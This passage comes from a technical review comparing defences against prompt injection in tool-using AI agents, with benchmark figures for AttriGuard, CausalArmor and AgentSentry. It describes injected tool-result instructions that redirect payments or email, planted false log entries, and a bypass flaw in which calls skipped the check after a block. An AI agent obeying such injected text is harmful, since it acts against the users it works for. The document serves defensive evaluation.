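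The paper's abstract gives 0% for both benchmarks, but its appendix gives much higher rates for the second, Agent Security Bench. The table shows averages over the same four kinds of attack, in a sample of 400 cases.

| Agent's model | Attack success without AttriGuard | Attack success with AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.1% | 51.6% |
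| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.9% | 38.2% |

He and colleagues attribute the remaining successful attacks mainly to the benchmark, which counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even if the user asked for it. AttriGuard allows such calls by design. The objection is reasonable, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 400 cases were of this kind, so we can't tell from the table how often AttriGuard really failed.

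AttriGuard lowered the completion rate for harmless AgentDojo tasks by about 3% overall. Gemini completed more tasks with AttriGuard than without it (67.4% compared with 57.6%), but Llama completed about 20% fewer travel tasks, some of which needed as many as 18 tool calls. AttriGuard tests each call separately, so it has more chances to block a legitimate one by mistake during a long task.

An operations agent that makes 25 legitimate calls during an investigation would have the same problem. If AttriGuard had a 1% chance of blocking each call, independently of the others, it would block at least one in about 22% of investigations.

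Llama used about twice as many tokens with AttriGuard, and tasks took about three times as long with both Gemini and Llama (41 seconds instead of 14 with Llama). The token count leaves out the model that rewrites the text and judges the calls, so total token use would be more than double. CaMeL, which also stopped every AgentDojo attack, was slower still at 165 seconds per task with Gemini, and it completed only 38.0% of harmless tasks with Gemini.

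Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defences in the same test.

### Influencing an action and authorizing it

AttriGuard measures whether outside text influenced a call, but an operator wants to know whether the user authorized it. The answers often match because an injected call usually depends on the injected text. They can differ when a legitimate task also depends on outside text.

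*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns which file to send only from a search result, so that result has to influence the call. If the result also contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address, sending that copy would depend on the result too, but the user never authorized that recipient. The paper presents a system that records the actions proposed in outside text and separately checks whether the user's request supports the operation, the recipient and the other arguments.

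Operations agents routinely need tool results to make the right call. An engineer may ask an agent to restart whichever checkout pod keeps crashing, without knowing the pod's name, so the agent has to get the name from the cluster. A detector that treated any strong influence from tool results as suspicious would flag much of the agent's normal work.

### Matched payments to Alice

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem directly, using 24 cases in which the outside text, the proposed action and its authorization can be changed one at a time. In most attack tests, all three change together, so a change in a detector's score could come from any of them.

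| Source of the account number | Agent pays | Did the user authorize it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Alice | Yes |
| A legitimate banking tool | Alice | Yes |
| A tool result | Mallory | No |

The first two rows show the same payment to Alice, with the same account number, and differ only in where that number came from. The 24 cases cover four kinds of action, with six cases each: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack.

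The researchers first studied a score based on CausalArmor, another 2026 defence. CausalArmor removes one part of the context at a time and measures how much less likely the proposed call becomes. In simplified form, the support that part s gives to call c is

support(s) = log p(c | whole context) − log p(c | context without s)

CausalArmor adjusts these values for length and compares the support from the user's request with the support from outside text. A lower score means the call depends more on outside text, which CausalArmor treats as a sign of attack.

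In all 24 cases, the score moved towards "attack" when the account number, or the equivalent detail, came from the legitimate tool instead of the user. This happened with both scoring models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The average shift was −1.18 with Llama and −1.01 with Gemma, and almost all of it came from the one detail whose source had changed.

The score still contained useful information about attacks. On average, the unauthorized action scored lower than the authorized action that relied on a tool, by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. But the harmless change of source shifted the score about twice as much. Ahad and colleagues found no threshold that cleanly separated the two groups. A threshold that flagged no authorized actions caught only 25% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

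This is strong evidence about the score, because the authorized actions were identical, but weaker evidence about CausalArmor as a product. The researchers had no released code for the part they studied, so they rebuilt the score from the published description. CausalArmor also responds to a suspicious score by cleaning the outside text, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily stop the task. In a separate check of 26 harmless decisions, the rebuilt version started cleaning in 18, which took 2.4 seconds on average.

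The 24 constructed cases don't show how often legitimate actions depend on tools in practice. In a set of 29 decisions from ordinary benchmark tasks, the user's request had more influence than tool results in 75.0% of decisions where the user had supplied the necessary detail, but in only 16.7% where the agent had to look it up. The pattern therefore occurs outside the constructed cases, though the set was small and none of the decisions involved a cluster.

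### AttriGuard in the matched test

The result for the CausalArmor-style score may not apply to AttriGuard, because AttriGuard's rewriting is supposed to keep details such as account numbers. Ahad and colleagues therefore tested AttriGuard separately on matched authorized and unauthorized actions, with 240 checks for each type of action across the 24 cases.

AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones. The 95% confidence interval for the unauthorized rate minus the authorized rate runs from −36.3 to +14.6 percentage points. Because this interval includes zero, the result doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks authorized actions more often, but it also gives no evidence that AttriGuard blocks unauthorized actions more often.

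The route that the calls took through AttriGuard helps to explain this.

| Stage | Authorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly matched the replay, so AttriGuard allowed them | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Went to the judging model | 169 of 240 | 101 of 240 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 of 169 (66%) | 86 of 101 (85%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorized actions, but fewer of them reached it because more than half matched the replay exactly. The model had proposed those actions even after AttriGuard weakened the outside text. When that happens, a payment to Mallory can match the replay and go through, while the correct payment to Alice differs from it and needs the judge's approval. The judge's instructions make this worse, because they describe the replayed calls as the ground truth about what is safe. Ahad and colleagues did not establish why the replay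 chose the unauthorized action so often.

### AttriGuard in live runs

In a second experiment, Ahad and colleagues had agents carry out 14 tasks from beginning to end. The outside text contained no added instruction, an instruction that agreed with the user's request, or one that conflicted with it. They ran each task with each kind of text five times with AttriGuard and five times without it, 420 runs in total. The table shows how many of the 70 runs in each condition ended with the unauthorized or authorized outcome.

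| Outside text | Unauthorized outcome, without → with AttriGuard | Authorized outcome, without → with AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 0 → 0 | 41 → 35 |
| Agrees with the user | 0 → 0 | 60 → 52 |
| Conflicts with the user | 17 → 2 | 38 → 47 |

With conflicting text, unauthorized outcomes fell from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. The researchers expected AttriGuard to prevent more authorized outcomes when the text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but the opposite happened. The rise from 38 to 47 authorized outcomes is too uncertain to show a general benefit. The experiment also used only one fixed conflicting instruction, so it doesn't show how AttriGuard would perform against an attacker who adapts.

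These figures are compatible with the matched test, which measured something different. In that test, AttriGuard blocked 36.3% of the unauthorized calls it was given. The fall from 24.3% to 2.9% is in the share of whole runs that ended in harm, which also depends on how often the agent proposes the harmful call, whether the same call appears in the replay, and what the agent does after a block. If AttriGuard had stopped only 36.3% of the harmful runs, about 15% of all runs would still have ended in harm. The live figure of 2.9% suggests that the calls in the matched test were not typical of those that agents made in the live tasks.

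With conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. It also blocked nine authorized proposals, and none of those runs ended with the authorized outcome. An operator who counted only blocked calls could not tell these two kinds of block apart. In a cluster, the first kind might prevent an outage, and the second might prolong one because the agent never makes the repair.

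Ahad and colleagues also found a flaw in the version of AttriGuard they tested. After some blocks, the next group of tool calls could run without being checked. This happened to 18 of the 168 sensitive calls in the defended runs. Fifteen had an authorized effect, two had the unauthorized effect and one had neither. Only two defended runs ended with the unauthorized outcome, so this flaw probably accounts for both. A small code change restored the check, and the researchers completed responsible disclosure. An operator would need to test the whole program, including what it does after a block, because even a sound detection rule can't stop a call that skips the check.

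### How far He and colleagues anticipate the criticism

The AttriGuard paper predates the audit but addresses some of the same issues. It defines an unauthorized influence as one that goes beyond what the user's task warrants, so not every dependence on outside text counts as an attack. It also says that the test becomes weaker as the user delegates more decisions to outside content. According to the paper, the attribution is still correct in such cases, but it cannot by itself verify that the delegated content is genuine.

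This fairly describes the limit for heavily delegated tasks, but it doesn't fully address the matched test, in which the user had chosen Alice and delegated at most finding her account number.

This limit matters for operations agents that repair faults. AttriGuard's rewriting weakens the wording of a text but tries to preserve evidence, so a replay might still contain a false explanation like those Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs. The agent might then choose the same harmful repair again, and AttriGuard would allow the call.

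### Four replays in AgentSentry

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses replay, but runs its test at a different point, each time a tool returns new text. It changes both the user's request and the tool result. In two of the four replays, it replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the text is meant to direct the agent.

| | Original tool result | Cleaned tool result |
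|---|---|---|
| User's request | Produces the call the agent is about to make | Shows whether that call survives the cleaning |
| Fixed question | Finds any action the text calls for | Shows whether that action disappears |

AgentSentry's main rule raises an alarm if cleaning the tool result removes both the agent's call and the action that the fixed question uncovered. The second condition reduces false alarms, since a harmless variation in the agent's next call can't trigger the rule by itself. AgentSentry also looks for a gradual change over three tool results, and for instructions in an earlier result that the agent follows only later.

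When AgentSentry detects an attack, it removes the instructions it found and lets the agent continue from the cleaned text. In one set of 560 attacked tasks, the agent completed 92.3% of the user's tasks this way, compared with 55.4% for a version that stopped the task at each alarm. No attack succeeded with either version.

On AgentDojo, Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks against AgentSentry in 949 cases with each of three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max), and AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. It did worse in longer workflows, where the injected text might take effect many steps after the agent read it. In these workflows, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, compared with 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. An operations agent that reads an injected line early in a long investigation would be in a similar situation.

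AgentSentry's cleaning removes instructions but does not check facts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replay cannot determine whether a plausible value, such as a recipient's address, is correct. In a cluster, a false log entry that names the wrong service as the source of an outage could therefore survive the cleaning.

If the agent chooses an unexpected tool, *ActGuard* (2026) measures how much each earlier piece of text influenced the choice. If the task would normally need the tool, ActGuard traces addresses, recipients and commands in the arguments back to the tool results that supplied them. This tracing could help detect an injected change to the arguments of an expected call.

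### Other researchers' tests of AttriGuard

Two of these papers also tested AttriGuard and got less favourable results than its developers did. AgentDyn, in the last row, is a benchmark whose tasks depend more on information the agent finds while doing them.

| Source | Benchmark | Attack success with AttriGuard | Change in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | AgentDojo | 0% | About 3% lower overall |
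| Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo | 1.5–7.3% | 1 to 9 percentage points lower |
| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | AgentDojo | 0.5–0.7% | 7 to 13 points lower |
| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | AgentDyn | 1.0–1.2% | 15 to 18 points lower |

The papers used different agent models, and both of the later ones present a rival defence, so the differences between rows are approximate. But AttriGuard stopped most attacks in every test on AgentDojo. The performance loss on harmless tasks seems to be higher than the original 3%, especially when a task depends on what tools return, as one would expect from the criticism by Ahad and colleagues. Operations work probably resembles AgentDyn more than AgentDojo in its dependence on tool results.

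Zhang and colleagues found that AttriGuard intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. Task completion fell by less than that, so most of those tasks must still have succeeded. CausalArmor did worse in the same test. About 12% to 13% of attacks succeeded against it, and it intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks.

### What a cluster operator would need

To replay a call, an operator has to reproduce the moment just before the agent made it. Zhang and colleagues describe the requirements for AgentSentry, and most of them apply to any replay:

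- a saved copy of the agent's state, including the user's request, the conversation and any stored memory the agent used;
- the exact text that each tool returned, because a live log or pod list may have changed since;
- a way for the model to propose tool calls during the replay without running them;
- the same model version, system prompt, tool definitions and settings for generating text.

The operator also needs to know which parts of the context came from the user. As with Argus, a customer's ticket that reaches the model as the user's task would count as trusted, and an instruction injected into it would remain in every replay.

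Standard cluster records, such as the audit log, do not contain all of this. The gateway in Podala Narasimha's design also lacks the full context, because it handles tool calls and results but the agent contacts the model separately. The replay could run in the agent's own program, or in a proxy between the agent and the model, which would receive the whole context at each step. Either would have to hold the proposed call until the test ended. AgentSight could capture much of the context for a later replay, but it cannot hold a call.

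The delay may be acceptable before an agent deletes a workload, but less so before each of the many read commands in an investigation. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry increased the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. *ExpGuard* (2026), a defence against corrupted notes that agents reuse from earlier tasks, runs its replays beforehand and uses the results to train a model that makes the live decisions.

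An operator could ask a person to confirm a call that fails the test instead of blocking it, as He and colleagues suggest for long tasks. This would reduce the harm from false alarms if someone is available to answer.

Replay could also help after an incident. A trace identifier alone is not enough to establish that a log line caused an agent to restart a service, but an investigator with the saved context could rerun the step with and without that line and compare the results.

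One replay of each version might mislead the investigator, because the model's choice is partly random. Suppose the agent would restart the service in 60% of runs whether or not the line was there. A single replay without the line would then have a 40% chance of no restart, which would wrongly make the line look like the cause. Repeating both versions many times would make this mistake less likely.

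Setting the model to give its most likely answer each time reduces variation between runs but may not remove it. He et al. used this setting and still saw occasional differences, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different versions of the model or its infrastructure. An operator who runs the model on their own machines can keep the exact version for later replays. With a commercial provider, the version that made the call may no longer be available when the investigation starts.
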